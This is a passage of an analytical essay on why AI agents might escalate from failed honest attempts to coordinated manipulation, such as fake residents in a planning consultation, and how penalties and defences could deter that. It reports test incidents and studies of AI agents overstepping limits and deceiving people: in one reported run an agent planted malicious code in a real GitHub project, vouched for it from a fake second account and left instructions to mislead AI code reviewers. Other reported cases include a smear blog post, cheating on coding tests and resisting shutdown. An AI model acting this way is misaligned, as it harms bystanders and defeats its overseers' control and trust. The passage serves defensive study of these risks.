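where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve. With 200 people and s at 45%, the leader has a 24% chance of surviving. A gamble that moves s to 35% or 55% with equal probability raises that to 39%. At 55%, the leader has a 76% chance, and a gamble of the same size would lower it to 61%. The leader gambles when losing and plays safe when winning, without any psychological quirk. Goemans and Fey apply this to Germany's decision in early 1917 to launch unrestricted submarine warfare, which its leaders knew would probably bring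 the United States into the war.

The permit agent has similar incentives if its developer will replace it after a refusal. The agent bears none of the damage to the developer's reputation, so once refusal looks likely, it has little to lose from a campaign that will probably fail. As in the earlier case of the failing project, the incentive comes from having little to lose, and the agent would have it even if the project had been hopeless from the start. The theory also explains more directly why a leader carries on than why a leader would choose something larger, and it applies only if someone punishes the leader as harshly for stopping as for losing.

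Training can supply that last condition. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* that if a model is rewarded only for success, attempting a long shot always has a higher expected reward than a safe fallback such as admitting that it is stuck. If success is rewarded with 1, an error with 0 and the fallback with c, the model should try only when its chance of success is above c. Standard training methods handled this badly, and in a maze task the model sometimes learned to take the fallback every time. With a modified objective, a model trained to be cautious cut its errors on a mathematics competition from 79.1% to 8.9%, while its success rate fell by only 3.1 percentage points. None of the tasks involved manipulating anyone, but the incentive doesn't depend on the task, so an agent rewarded only for approved permits has no reason to report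 that honest methods have failed.

### Telling the explanations apart

These explanations can all account for a small failure followed by a large campaign, but they predict different responses when an assessor changes the circumstances.

| Possible cause of the escalation | Change that should reduce it |
|---|---|
| The agent infers that only large campaigns work | Good evidence that large campaigns fail too |
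| Quiet failures convinced it that nobody is checking | Evidence that someone is |
| It wants to justify its earlier choices | Presenting the same failures as another agent's |
| It wants to win back its losses | Writing off the losses before it chooses |
| It expects to be replaced if it stops | Letting it stop without being replaced |

An agent that follows Bayes' rule should respond to another agent's failures just as it does to its own, provided the circumstances were the same. If it escalates only after its own failures, inference alone can't explain the escalation.

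## How today's AI agents respond when they are refused

The best-documented case of an AI agent manipulating real people after a setback happened between 25 and 28 July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading AI models, had challenged agents to break into a small simulated network and retrieve a protected piece of data. After failing with the permitted methods, one agent tried to slip malicious code into a stranger's software project. When someone objected, the agent invented a second person to vouch for it. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. The agent ran on Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model that only selected organisations can use.

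### What happened in July 2026

AISI ran the challenge 122 times on seven models. In 10 of those runs, according to its *Incident Report*, the models went beyond the test and took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of the 10 runs to Mythos 5.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
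|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

About one in five Mythos 5 runs went wrong. Most of the 19 actions were part of one agent's sustained effort, not separate incidents.

The test conditions made trouble more likely. To measure the models' full capabilities, AISI allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. It also gave some agents faulty instructions that put the intended route into the network off limits. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route anyway in 7 of 10 such runs. Near-impossible tasks may well push models toward drastic methods, but AISI saw similar behaviour in some runs where the agent had the instructions it needed.

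The order of events in the most serious run comes from Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) and SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*:

1. The agent tried the permitted methods and failed. Its instructions were faulty, so those methods had almost no chance of working.
2. It noticed a machine in the test network contacting GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and concluded that it could get in by planting malicious code in a project there. The project it chose belonged to a developer with no connection to the test.
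3. It opened a GitHub account in the guise of a human programmer, proposed a change with malicious code hidden in it, and sent emails urging the project's maintainer to accept the change.
4. Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, examined the change and warned publicly that it was malicious.
5. The agent altered the code and claimed that the malicious part was left over from private testing. From a second account, posing as someone who used the program, it said it had reviewed the change and found it helpful.
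6. The maintainer closed the request for security reasons.

The agent kept arguing its case until it used up the amount of text AISI had allowed it. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that the attempt lasted 34 hours.

Demir told Reuters, according to NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student, And Then Created 'Fake Persona'*, that he thought his opponent was human because it was clearly lying to him. SC Media adds that he began to doubt his conclusion after both accounts contradicted him, until he ran the code in isolation and confirmed it was malicious. One person's experience is weak evidence, but the pressure from just two accounts resembles what Song and colleagues measured in group discussions.

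Most of the other runs involved less persuasion. According to XenoSpectrum, Mythos 5 repeatedly guessed at a password in six of the eight others, and in five it planted instructions meant to mislead any AI system that reviewed its code. One agent also left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, with directions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used the accounts left from this failed attempt, so they had less to set up.

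### One maintainer and a second account

In the permit case, an equivalent agent would try the honest route, fail, and then post as a resident. If a neighbour called the comment a fake, the agent would post as a second resident to defend the first. The agent on GitHub escalated in both ways. It switched from attacking its assigned target to deceiving people outside the test, and then it added an account.

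Two accounts vouching for each other are coordinated, but they are far from a mass campaign. The agent also had little reason to run one, because a single maintainer made the decision. It was arguing with one critic, so a second account was enough to give its side a majority, and a hundred accounts would have looked implausible. Its use of only two accounts on GitHub is therefore poor evidence that it would use only a few in a consultation, where councillors expect many comments.

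The total number of fake identities can also overstate how far an agent has escalated. GitHub suspended one account during the tests, and AISI reports that the agent considered adopting a new identity after the public challenge. Replacing a suspended account doesn't make the campaign larger, so an assessor should count how many identities are active at once.

The agent may have worked out that one voice was too weak, but its behaviour also fits a simpler explanation, that it kept trying things until it ran out of budget. By the time the second account appeared, a sceptic was already examining everything the first had written, so the risk of exposure was very high. But the agent apparently had little to lose, since an unsolved challenge counted as a failure whether or not anyone exposed the fake programmer. Another attempt took little effort, so it was worth making whatever the agent believed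 about increasing returns.

A calculation about returns would leave other evidence. For example, the agent might decide how many accounts to use before opening the first, or use more when it had more people to convince. AISI's researchers later had access to the model's full written reasoning, but they used it to study whether the agent believed its targets were real and did not examine how it chose the number of accounts. There is also no larger sample to examine. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic had never seen social engineering of this kind aimed at real people in an earlier incident or internal test.

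### Replaying the decision

In October 2026, Anthropic and AISI each published experiments that replayed the incident in simulation. Anthropic restarted the agent many times from different points in the record. From early points, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays. When the researchers edited the agent's earlier reasoning to mention that its actions might harm real people, the rate fell to 13%.

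Once the attack was under way, similar information had little effect. The agent stopped on its own in 2% of replays from the middle or late stages, and in 5% when the researchers had edited the record to show that it was dealing with real developers. Anthropic tentatively calls this "momentum".

Several things could make an agent carry on with an attack. The accounts and messages already exist, so continuing takes less work than starting did. The permitted alternatives have already failed. A language model also tends to continue in the style of the preceding text, which by the middle of the attack is a long record of deception. The replays don't separate these causes. The two edits also differed, since one changed the agent's reasoning and the other changed the facts it was given.

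In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI (2026) started from the moment when the agent was about to submit the malicious change. Agents on long tasks periodically replace their history with a summary. The researchers edited this summary to include up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let the agent carry on or asked it questions about the attack.

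With about four edits, Mythos 5 said more often than not that attacking would be harmful and out of scope. But even with all 16 edits, it kept attacking in all 25 replays. Also adding a section that explicitly told it not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 replays.

The two sets of replays seem to disagree about whether evidence of harm changes what agents do. This may be partly because AISI's replays began later, but the form of the evidence may explain more. Anthropic put the thought of harm directly into the agent's reasoning, whereas AISI put facts into the agent's notes and left it to infer the harm. Agents often didn't make that inference while working. Depending on the model, the reasoning mentioned real-world harm in only 11–57% of the replays in which the agent attacked.

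That bears on Thorstad's objection that agents have other values besides the goal they are pursuing. If an agent expresses a scruple only when asked about it, the scruple doesn't lower the value of a campaign. An assessor who asks the permit agent whether it would be wrong to invent residents may therefore learn very little about what it will do, even if its answer is excellent.

### What the agent inferred from its failures

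When Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it often argued on poor grounds that the maintainer was part of the exercise. For example, it cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence, though many human programmers use such assistants. The researchers identified 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that would let the agent continue.

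Two of the arguments started from the agent's failures. In about a third of answers, the agent reasoned that the challenge must have a solution. In about a quarter, it reasoned that this way in must be intended because every other way was blocked.

In the permit example, failed small attempts could teach an agent that only large ones work. Here, the agent instead treated the failure of permitted methods as evidence that a forbidden one was permitted. An agent that reasons this way can escalate even if it has no view on whether larger attempts work better, so good evidence that large campaigns fail wouldn't stop it. Clear limits might, since the explicit instruction not to attack had a large effect.

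Järviniemi and colleagues call the pattern "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to complete the task. Their evidence is mostly what the model wrote about itself, which they acknowledge is hard to verify. The agent may have attacked for reasons it never wrote down, and produced the arguments only because somebody asked.

### A hundred simulated challenges

To find out whether July's behaviour was an isolated case, the same researchers tested eight models on 100 simulated hacking challenges. The main results cover two to five attempts at each challenge. Every challenge opened with a summary of earlier failed attempts. The table shows the share of attempts in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to a target outside the challenge.

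| Model | Attempts that reached delivery |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

Every challenge began with failure, so these rates can't show how much the failures contributed. Testing the same models on the same challenges after no failures, one failure and ten would show this. The results also measure how far each attack got rather than how many identities the agent used. Opus 4.8, for instance, created a fake identity in 27% of attempts but went on to influence a human reviewer in only 6%. It often ran out of room for its reasoning, so both figures might have been higher in longer tests.

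The models also held back for different reasons. Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to open an account. The other five mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. GPT-5.5's score of zero is therefore less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because GPT-5.5 might have attacked an easier target.

The replays of the July incident strengthen that suspicion. When the researchers gave GPT-5.5 the summary of Mythos 5's half-finished attack, it frequently continued the attack. So did Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, which had almost never delivered an attack in the simulated challenges. The researchers counted preparation as continuing the attack in the replays, so the rates aren't directly comparable with those from the challenges. Still, a model that rarely starts a deception may continue one that it finds in its own notes. The permit agent's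 campaign might therefore continue even if its developer replaced it halfway through with a better-behaved model, if the new model received the notes.

All of this evidence comes from hacking challenges, and Järviniemi and colleagues make no claim beyond them. Anthropic's statement in The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, however, describes the underlying failures as not necessarily specific to such incidents. A consultation differs from a hacking challenge in at least one important way, because an agent would have no obvious excuse for believing that the residents and councillors are simulated.

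### Better behaviour or better recognition of tests

Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 began the attack much less often. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that in replays where Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, three other models, including Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, did so 0–13% of the time. Anthropic suggests that improved training may be part of the reason.

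AISI's researchers doubt that anyone can tell. In the simulated challenges, Mythos 5 considered whether it was in an alignment test (a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend) in only 2% of attempts. The newer Anthropic models did so much more often. A model that suspects it is in such a test may behave well even if it would misbehave elsewhere. Anthropic's replays have another weakness because the newer models were continuing a record that another model had written.

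Suspecting that the environment is fake can have the opposite effect. GPT-6 Astra said in 89% of its attempts that its tool results were fabricated, and it still tried to deliver an attack in 32%. If it believed it wasn't dealing with real people, the 32% may overstate how often it would attack on the real internet, though the attacks broke its instructions either way. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) also found that it attacked more often than the two earlier OpenAI models, so the improvement in Anthropic's later models isn't a general trend.

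The dispute is unresolved, and more tests of the same kind won't settle it while models keep getting better at recognising tests. Until someone compares these results with behaviour in ordinary use, an assessor should treat a low rate from a model that often mentions being tested as a lower bound on its rate outside tests.

### The blog post about a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, an agent using the name MJ Rathbun proposed a code change to matplotlib, a widely used charting program. Scott Shambaugh, one of its maintainers, rejected the change, and the agent published a blog post attacking him. PC Gamer quotes Shambaugh as warning that smear campaigns work, even against people who live blamelessly.

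Here the agent escalated by using a more harmful method, without inventing a crowd of supporters. It also reached a large audience because news outlets covered the story. Ars Technica then retracted its article, which contained quotations that an AI tool had made up. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh pointed out that a major news outlet had now put false information about him into the public record.

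It is harder to establish how much a human was involved. At first nobody claimed the agent. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026) describes how its operator later came forward and explained that the agent ran on OpenClaw, software for running AI agents, had its own accounts, and switched between several companies' models. The operator then deleted the machine it ran on.

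So a person set the agent up and could stop it. It is unclear who thought of attacking Shambaugh, and the main witness has an interest in the answer. Standing instructions about the agent's personality could have mattered as much as a direct order to write the post. Gizmodo's *It's Probably a Bit Much to Say This AI Agent Cyberbullied* argues that much of the coverage too readily accepted that the agent acted independently. That caution is reasonable, and the case is much weaker evidence than the AISI incident, where investigators had the full record. The agent also switched between models, which makes it hard to attribute the post to any one of them.

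### Experiments on escalating commitment

Controlled experiments can isolate the effect of failure in a way that incidents like these can't. In Barkett and colleagues' version of Staw's investment task, pairs of peers escalated 99% of the time, compared with 46% for pairs with a senior and a junior member. When the researchers combined organisational pressure with personal stakes, the model put an average of 69% of the money into the failing part of the company. The circumstances of the decision therefore mattered more than any fixed tendency to escalate.

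Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) found behavior closer to chasing losses in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*. Models playing a simulated slot machine went bankrupt much more often when they could choose how much to bet. An agent that can choose how many accounts to use has a similar freedom.

Neither experiment involved deceiving anyone, and both measured only one kind of escalation, persistence with a single course of action. If the permit agent abandoned its fake residents and threatened a council member instead, it would be escalating, but the change would count as cutting its losses in an investment task. The result for pairs of peers is worth testing again with agents that have tools and a shared goal, since some of the agents in AISI's tests were already reusing each other's accounts.

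### What training rewards

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks many times and training makes whatever it did in the successful attempts more likely. Training can therefore strengthen only behaviour that the model tries. Suppose a model practises on permits like the one in the example, and succeeds when it wins a permit it would otherwise have lost. The figures are invented.

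| Approach | Share of attempts | Success rate | Successes in 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep trying honest methods | 90% | 30% | 2,700 |
| Post from one fake account | 9.99% | 10% | 100 |
| Run 100 fake accounts | 0.01% | 60% | 0.6 |

Training favours approaches that beat the average success rate of 28%, so it makes honest persistence slightly more common and single fake accounts less common. The large campaign is the most successful of the three, but the model tries it about once in 10,000 attempts, and it has a 55% chance of never earning a reward. Training on these tasks may therefore produce a persistent agent with no learned habit of running campaigns.

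The result changes if honest methods can't succeed. The average success rate then falls to about 1%, so training would reinforce the use of a single fake account, which works 10% of the time. A developer who included tasks that can't be done honestly and rewarded success without checking the method would teach the model small-scale manipulation. AISI's faulty instructions accidentally created such a task, though in a test rather than in training.

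From there the model might work its way up to larger campaigns, depending on the shape of the response. With the S-shaped response in the opening section, ten accounts add only about one percentage point. Since councils approve 40% of permits anyway, the model would need about 19,000 attempts at each size to distinguish that gain from chance. Forty accounts add 17 points, which would take only about 70 attempts at each size to detect, but the model would first have to try a campaign that large. Trial and error is therefore a poor way to get past the flat part of the curve. An agent that can plan can work out that a large campaign might succeed before it has ever run one, so it doesn't have to cross the flat part step by step.

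Most training tasks probably involve things like writing code, where it helps to try another route when the first one fails, rather than dealing with councillors or residents. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij and colleagues, December 2026) offers a mathematical framework for how traits spread during such training. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work across many environments. Persistence is such a strategy, unlike posting as local residents, so an agent would more plausibly enter a consultation with a general habit of not giving up than with a learned preference for large campaigns.

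Järviniemi and colleagues suspect something similar of Mythos 5. They suggest its training may have favoured reasoning that reaches whatever conclusion lets it continue the task, though they had no detailed information about how Anthropic trained it.

Training can also change what the agent treats as success. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark and colleagues, July 2026) tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run that had no safety training. The researchers taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions did what the grader wanted more often. If the permit agent's training scored only approvals, the agent might pursue approval by means the developer would never accept.

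When manipulation succeeds in training, the model can learn it directly. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on approval from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while treating the others normally. Manipulating everyone would have brought a weak average return, and the models learned to choose their targets instead of making a larger effort. An agent that learned to treat councils this way would look for the one member it could mislead, and might need only one account to do it.

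## Choosing penalties and defences that do not favour large campaigns

A penalty for manipulation can affect both whether an agent runs a campaign and how large a campaign it chooses. Economists have studied the same effect in human crime since the 1960s, and their work gives reason for caution about punishing every manipulation attempt equally harshly.

### The chance and the size of a penalty

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an article first published in 1968, assumed that people offend when they expect to gain more from it than from any other use of their time. The expected benefit of an offence is

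pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y)

where p is the chance of conviction, Y is the offender's income including the proceeds, f is the fine and U is how much the offender values a given sum. For someone who values every dollar equally, this is just Y − pf, so a 10% chance of a $1,000 fine deters as much as a certain fine of $100. Catching offenders is expensive and raising a fine is cheap, which seems to favour very large penalties that few people ever face.

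Becker also reported a common view among judges that raising the chance of punishment deters more than raising its size. The permit agent illustrates one reason. Its value formula can be rearranged as

value = gain − d × (gain + loss) − cost

An agent that is exposed forfeits its gain and also incurs the loss, so a higher risk of exposure, d, hurts it in two ways. The table uses the S-shaped response.

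| What the defender changes | 1 account | 10 accounts | 100 accounts | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (loss of 50, detection rate of 0.1% per account) | −0.05 | 0.98 | 46.5 | 100 accounts |
| Loss of 550 for 100 accounts only | −0.05 | 0.98 | −1.1 | 10 accounts |
| Loss of 550 at every size | −0.55 | −4.0 | −1.1 | Nothing |
| Detection rate of 0.75% per account | −0.38 | −2.3 | −1.2 | Nothing |

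As found earlier, the large campaign is no longer worthwhile once the loss reaches about 540 or the detection rate reaches about 0.73%, so detection has to rise by a smaller factor than the loss. If only the large campaign's loss rises, the agent switches to ten accounts. This is still a big improvement for the defender, because ten accounts raise the chance of approval by 2 percentage points instead of 60. A loss of about 150 for using ten accounts would deter that too, so the defender doesn't need to impose a loss of 540 on everyone.

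A loss of 540 has no obvious source, though. The permit is worth only 100 to the agent, so when the council refuses it, the agent loses a 40% chance worth 40. The developer, the AI company or a court would have to impose the other 500, in a form the agent cares about.

### When a flat penalty favours the larger offence

A flat penalty is the same for small and large offences. *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (Stigler 1974, first published in 1970) gives the classic objection that a thief who will lose a hand for taking $5 might as well take $5,000. To discourage the larger theft, the law has to punish it more heavily, and economists call the effect of this extra punishment marginal deterrence.

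Yet the flat loss of 550 in the table worked because the risk of exposure rose from 0.1% for one account to 9.5% for a hundred, so the expected penalty rose with the size of the campaign. A flat penalty becomes dangerous when the risk of exposure is also flat. Suppose the AI company audits the agent's logs, giving a campaign of any size a 10% chance of exposure, and the response is gradual.

| Loss on exposure | 1 account | 10 accounts | 100 accounts | Best choice |
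|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 at every size | −4.2 | −1.0 | 5.5 | 100 accounts |
| 200 at every size | −19.2 | −16.0 | −9.5 | Nothing |
| 50 for 1 or 10 accounts, 200 for 100 | −4.2 | −1.0 | −9.5 | Nothing |
| 10 for 1 or 10 accounts, 200 for 100 | −0.2 | 3.0 | −9.5 | 10 accounts |

In the first row, the expected loss is 5 at every size, so it does not change which size is best for the agent. It rules out the small campaigns, whose gains are too small to cover it, and leaves only the large one, which is the outcome to avoid. The last row shows the drawback of leniency, since the agent would run ten accounts if the council merely discarded a small campaign's comments and judged the application on its merits.

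Stigler also pointed out that a career criminal has reason to attempt a few big thefts instead of many small ones, because each offence carries its own chance of capture and the police learn more about an offender's habits with every arrest. An agent that works in many towns is in a similar position if one discovery would end its work in all of them.

These arguments don't always favour graded penalties. Shavell (1992), in *A Note on Optimal Deterrence When Individuals Choose Among Harmful Acts*, showed that penalties should rise more steeply with harm when offenders choose among several harmful acts, provided that every act is equally likely to be detected. If the authorities can direct their effort at particular acts, the best penalties are the same for every act. A defender who can do this can use one penalty for all attempts and look harder for large campaigns. This option is useful for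 AI because a company that already deletes a model for posting one fake comment has no harsher penalty for posting a hundred.

Mookherjee and Png (1994), in *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law*, studied enforcement when authorities monitor all levels of an activity at the same rate. They concluded that for minor acts the expected penalty should rise by less than the harm does, and that some very minor acts should be legal. A council might apply this by letting real residents use AI to draft their comments, which would leave the developer's agent an easy, harmless way to gather support.

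Graded penalties become more useful when investigators are overstretched. *Preventing crime waves* (Bond and Hagerty, 2009) models two potential offenders and an authority that can investigate only one. Suppose a severe offence is worth 7 and the penalty is 10. If only one person offends, the authority has a 90% chance of picking the right person, so the expected penalty is 9 and the offence doesn't pay. If both offend, each has a 50% chance of being caught and an expected penalty of 5, so the offence pays. The same rules can sustain either no crime or a crime wave. Bond and Hagerty found that some reduction in the penalty for moderate offences always helps in a crime wave, but often does harm otherwise. A council clerk who has time to check only 20 comments could face a wave if AI makes campaigns cheap enough for several developers to run them at once.

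Data on human offenders suggest that people shift toward more serious crimes when lesser ones carry similar penalties. California's "Three Strikes" law imposed very long sentences on repeat offenders for a broad set of crimes. *I'd rather be Hanged for a Sheep than a Lamb* estimates that the law cut participation in crime by 20% among offenders eligible for a second strike and by 28% among those eligible for a third. But the latter group became 9 percentage points more likely to commit violent crimes, and some offenders moved to neighbouring states. Suppose 20 of every 100 crimes had been violent. If the total fell to 72 and the violent share rose to 29%, there would still be about 21 violent crimes, so the law would have prevented only milder ones. Crinò, Immordino and Piccolo (2017), in *Marginal Deterrence at Work*, found that across US states over 50 years, crimes were less severe where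 penalties rose more steeply with severity. This is a correlation, and states with steeper penalties may differ in other ways.

### Whether a penalty reaches the agent

Shutting down or retraining a model after any manipulation is a flat penalty. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) describes penalties that become longer or stricter after repeated violations, such as removing an agent's tools, memory or communication channels, or excluding it from a network. In the paper's simulation, collusion fell sharply as the penalty rose. A company could revoke the permit agent's ability to post after one fake comment and withdraw the model after a coordinated campaign. Revoking the ability to post would also block the next comment, even if the penalty did not deter the agent.

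Deterrence also requires the agent to expect the penalty and count it as a loss. *Safety Cases* (2024) lists conditions for an argument that incentives will keep an AI system from misbehaving: the system has preferences, it might get caught, getting caught would leave it worse off, and nobody can steal its weights (the numbers that make up the model). *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that AI agents don't by default value money or freedom, so fines and imprisonment have no obvious equivalent. Developers could build agents that value them, but an agent that valued having its own money might put it before its user's interests, and one that valued freedom might resist shutdown. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) adds that such an agent might hide its faults to keep its authority.

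The penalty also has to fall on whatever holds the goal. *How to Count AIs* (2026) gives the example of identical twins. If Anna is always blamed for Betty's crimes, punishing Anna can't deter Betty unless Betty cares about her. If the twins share their aims, both have to face the penalty, or one will take the blame while the other carries on. Similarly, ending one conversation is no penalty for a model if all its copies share its goals. The paper cites tests by Palisade Research in which a model resisted shutdown more when told that it was the only copy and would never run again. At least some models therefore seem to treat losing one copy differently from losing all of them.

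Retraining changes the model's behaviour directly, so the next agent may not invent residents even if the last one never expected a penalty. But if the model posts only single fake comments in training and never runs a large campaign, the developer is relying on it to learn to avoid deception in general.

### What agents do when they hear about penalties

*Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) compared theories of crime with 18 documented incidents from 2026 and found no sign that the agents had anticipated sanctions. Developers, testing partners and victims bore the consequences. This evidence covers only agents that broke rules, in incidents that companies and testers chose to disclose. An agent deterred by a penalty would have left no incident to study.

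Experiments can include the agents that comply. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave five models coding tasks in which one test contradicted the specification, so an agent could pass every test only by cheating. Telling agents that a human auditor would review every change had no statistically significant effect overall. In a later analysis that included two more models, the warning reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating rate from 97% to 75% and Kimi K3's from 95% to 43%. It had little or no effect on the other three models that cheated.

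Some agents were also threatened with shutdown to pressure them to succeed, not to penalize cheating. The three original models that cheated did so at a rate of 67% with the threat and 68% without any pressure. Telling agents in one sentence that the specification takes priority over the tests eliminated cheating in all 280 episodes where it was tried. Clear instructions are easier to implement than any penalty, so a developer should first tell the permit agent that it may not pose as a resident and that it may report that it can't win approval honestly.

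Stating a penalty can even reduce compliance. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, had 12 models choose suppliers for a company. The law required an environmental certificate, and the cheapest certified supplier cost $2,400 more than the cheapest uncertified one. With no fine mentioned, Gemini 3 Flash obeyed in 100% of trials. When its instructions mentioned an unlikely audit and a $2,400 fine, it obeyed in 34%. With a likely audit and a $7,200 fine, it again obeyed in 100%. Okamoto and colleagues compare the drop with a study of daycare centres, where a fine for late pickups made parents come late more often because they treated it as a price.

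The models were told both that the fine was small and that audits were unlikely, so they may have reacted to weak enforcement and not to the fine itself. Five of the 12 models kept obeying in every trial under these conditions. The results are still a good reason not to tell an agent that it would lose 50 if exposed when it could gain 60. Telling agents about fines on others may be an easier deterrent. When the rule was worded less firmly and enforcement was weak, news that another company had been fined raised compliance from 8% to 92% for Grok 4.1 Fast and from 12% to 80% for Gemini.

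### Defences and what each one changes

Other defences change the remaining numbers in the value formula, and can work even if penalties do not deter the agent. Most of the proposals below come from Schroeder and colleagues, who argue for them but did not measure their effects.

Charging for each identity is better than imposing a fixed cost on each campaign, which a large campaign can spread over all its accounts. For the S-shaped campaign at a detection rate of 0.1%, the cost of 100 accounts would have to rise from 3 to about 49. Schroeder and colleagues suggest stronger cryptographic proof of identity, regular rechecks and small subscription fees. Fake accounts are expensive in Japan and Australia, which researchers partly attribute to photo ID rules. This is some evidence that identity checks raise costs, though not that they prevent campaigns. The checks also burden real people. Millions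 of internet users have no identity documents, biometric checks threaten privacy, and dissidents and whistleblowers may need anonymity to speak safely. Schroeder and colleagues therefore favour systems that verify people but let them post anonymously. A town consultation, for example, could confirm that a commenter lives in the area without publishing their name.

**Detection of coordination.** Comparing accounts adds much more risk to a large campaign than to a small one, so it provides marginal deterrence without a graded penalty. In the permit case, suppose each pair of accounts adds a 0.013% chance of exposure to the 0.1% for each account. The 100-account campaign is then worth −0.7, while ten accounts are still worth 0.7, so the agent cuts its campaign to ten. Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to run such detectors continuously, with public audits, and to look for coordination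 without judging whether posts are true. They warn that governments could use the rules selectively against platforms they dislike, and that platforms profit from the activity of fake accounts. Detectors can also raise false alarms, so anyone flagged needs a quick way to appeal.

**Shared warnings.** When one council finds a fake resident, it can alert the others. If this raised their detection rate from 0.1% to 1% per account, the S-shaped campaign's value would fall from 46.5 to −12.7. Schroeder and colleagues propose an international network of researchers and civil-society groups to pool such evidence, using narrowly defined data that protects privacy. Lists of suspected fake residents would include some real ones, so councils should share the methods they uncovered rather than the names. Lemieux and Abouzeid recommend counting the cases that safeguards contained as well as the failures.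 Without the contained cases, nobody can work out how often agents try.

**Labels.** Platforms could reduce the accounts' effect by labelling posts that are likely to come from a coordinated campaign, or by letting users hide them. The agent would give up its 100 accounts only if labels cut that effect from 60 points to about 10. That may be too much to expect, since people in Song and colleagues' experiment felt pressure from several agents even though they knew all of them were AI. Wrong labels would also discredit real people's opinions, and campaigns could exploit labelling by reporting their opponents as fake.

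**Human review at the point of decision.** In July 2026, a project maintainer rejected an agent's malicious code after two fake accounts had vouched for it. Human review happens last, so it can stop a campaign that every earlier defence missed. For example, a planning officer could phone a sample of commenters and give councillors each argument once, with the number of confirmed residents who made it. A hundred fake comments would then carry little more weight than one. However, this lets an official decide how councillors hear from the public, and residents who sign the same letter may reasonably want their numbers to count.

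Asking an agent to check its own work is a lighter form of review. In Okamoto and colleagues' experiment, models corrected many of their rule-breaking answers after a neutral request to double-check, and their compliant answers stayed compliant 80–100% of the time. With weak enforcement and no explicit order to obey the law, urgent deadlines cut every model's compliance to 9% or less, so rushed requests most need a human reviewer.

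The council could also reserve the power to reopen its decision if it later finds fraud. The agent would then face the risk of exposure over a year or more instead of the two weeks before the vote, which would make even weak detection effective. But honest developers would have to wait longer before they could safely build.

### Laws and company thresholds

Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, impairing their ability to make an informed decision in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Companies face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Authorities must consider the gravity of the violation and the number of people affected when they set a fine, so fines are graded below that maximum. But companies pay the fines, which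 affect the permit agent only through how those companies respond. It is also uncertain whether a warehouse permit won with fake comments would count as significant harm.

Lemieux and Abouzeid explain that California requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Deception by a model counts only if it materially increases catastrophic risk and occurs outside tests designed to provoke it. Nearly all the incidents Lemieux and Abouzeid studied appear to fall outside this definition, and a fake resident would too.

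Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework*, which sets out the abilities that would require extra precautions with a model. According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), the threshold concerns models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings. Google DeepMind (2026) calls the threshold exploratory, and version 3.1 of the framework, published in April 2026, still lists it under misuse. The section on misalignment covers stealth, a model's awareness of its situation and AI research, so an agent that invented residents on its own initiative would fit neither section well. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, criticises the framework for relying on the company's own judgement with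 little external accountability.

### Whether stopping small attempts selects for large ones

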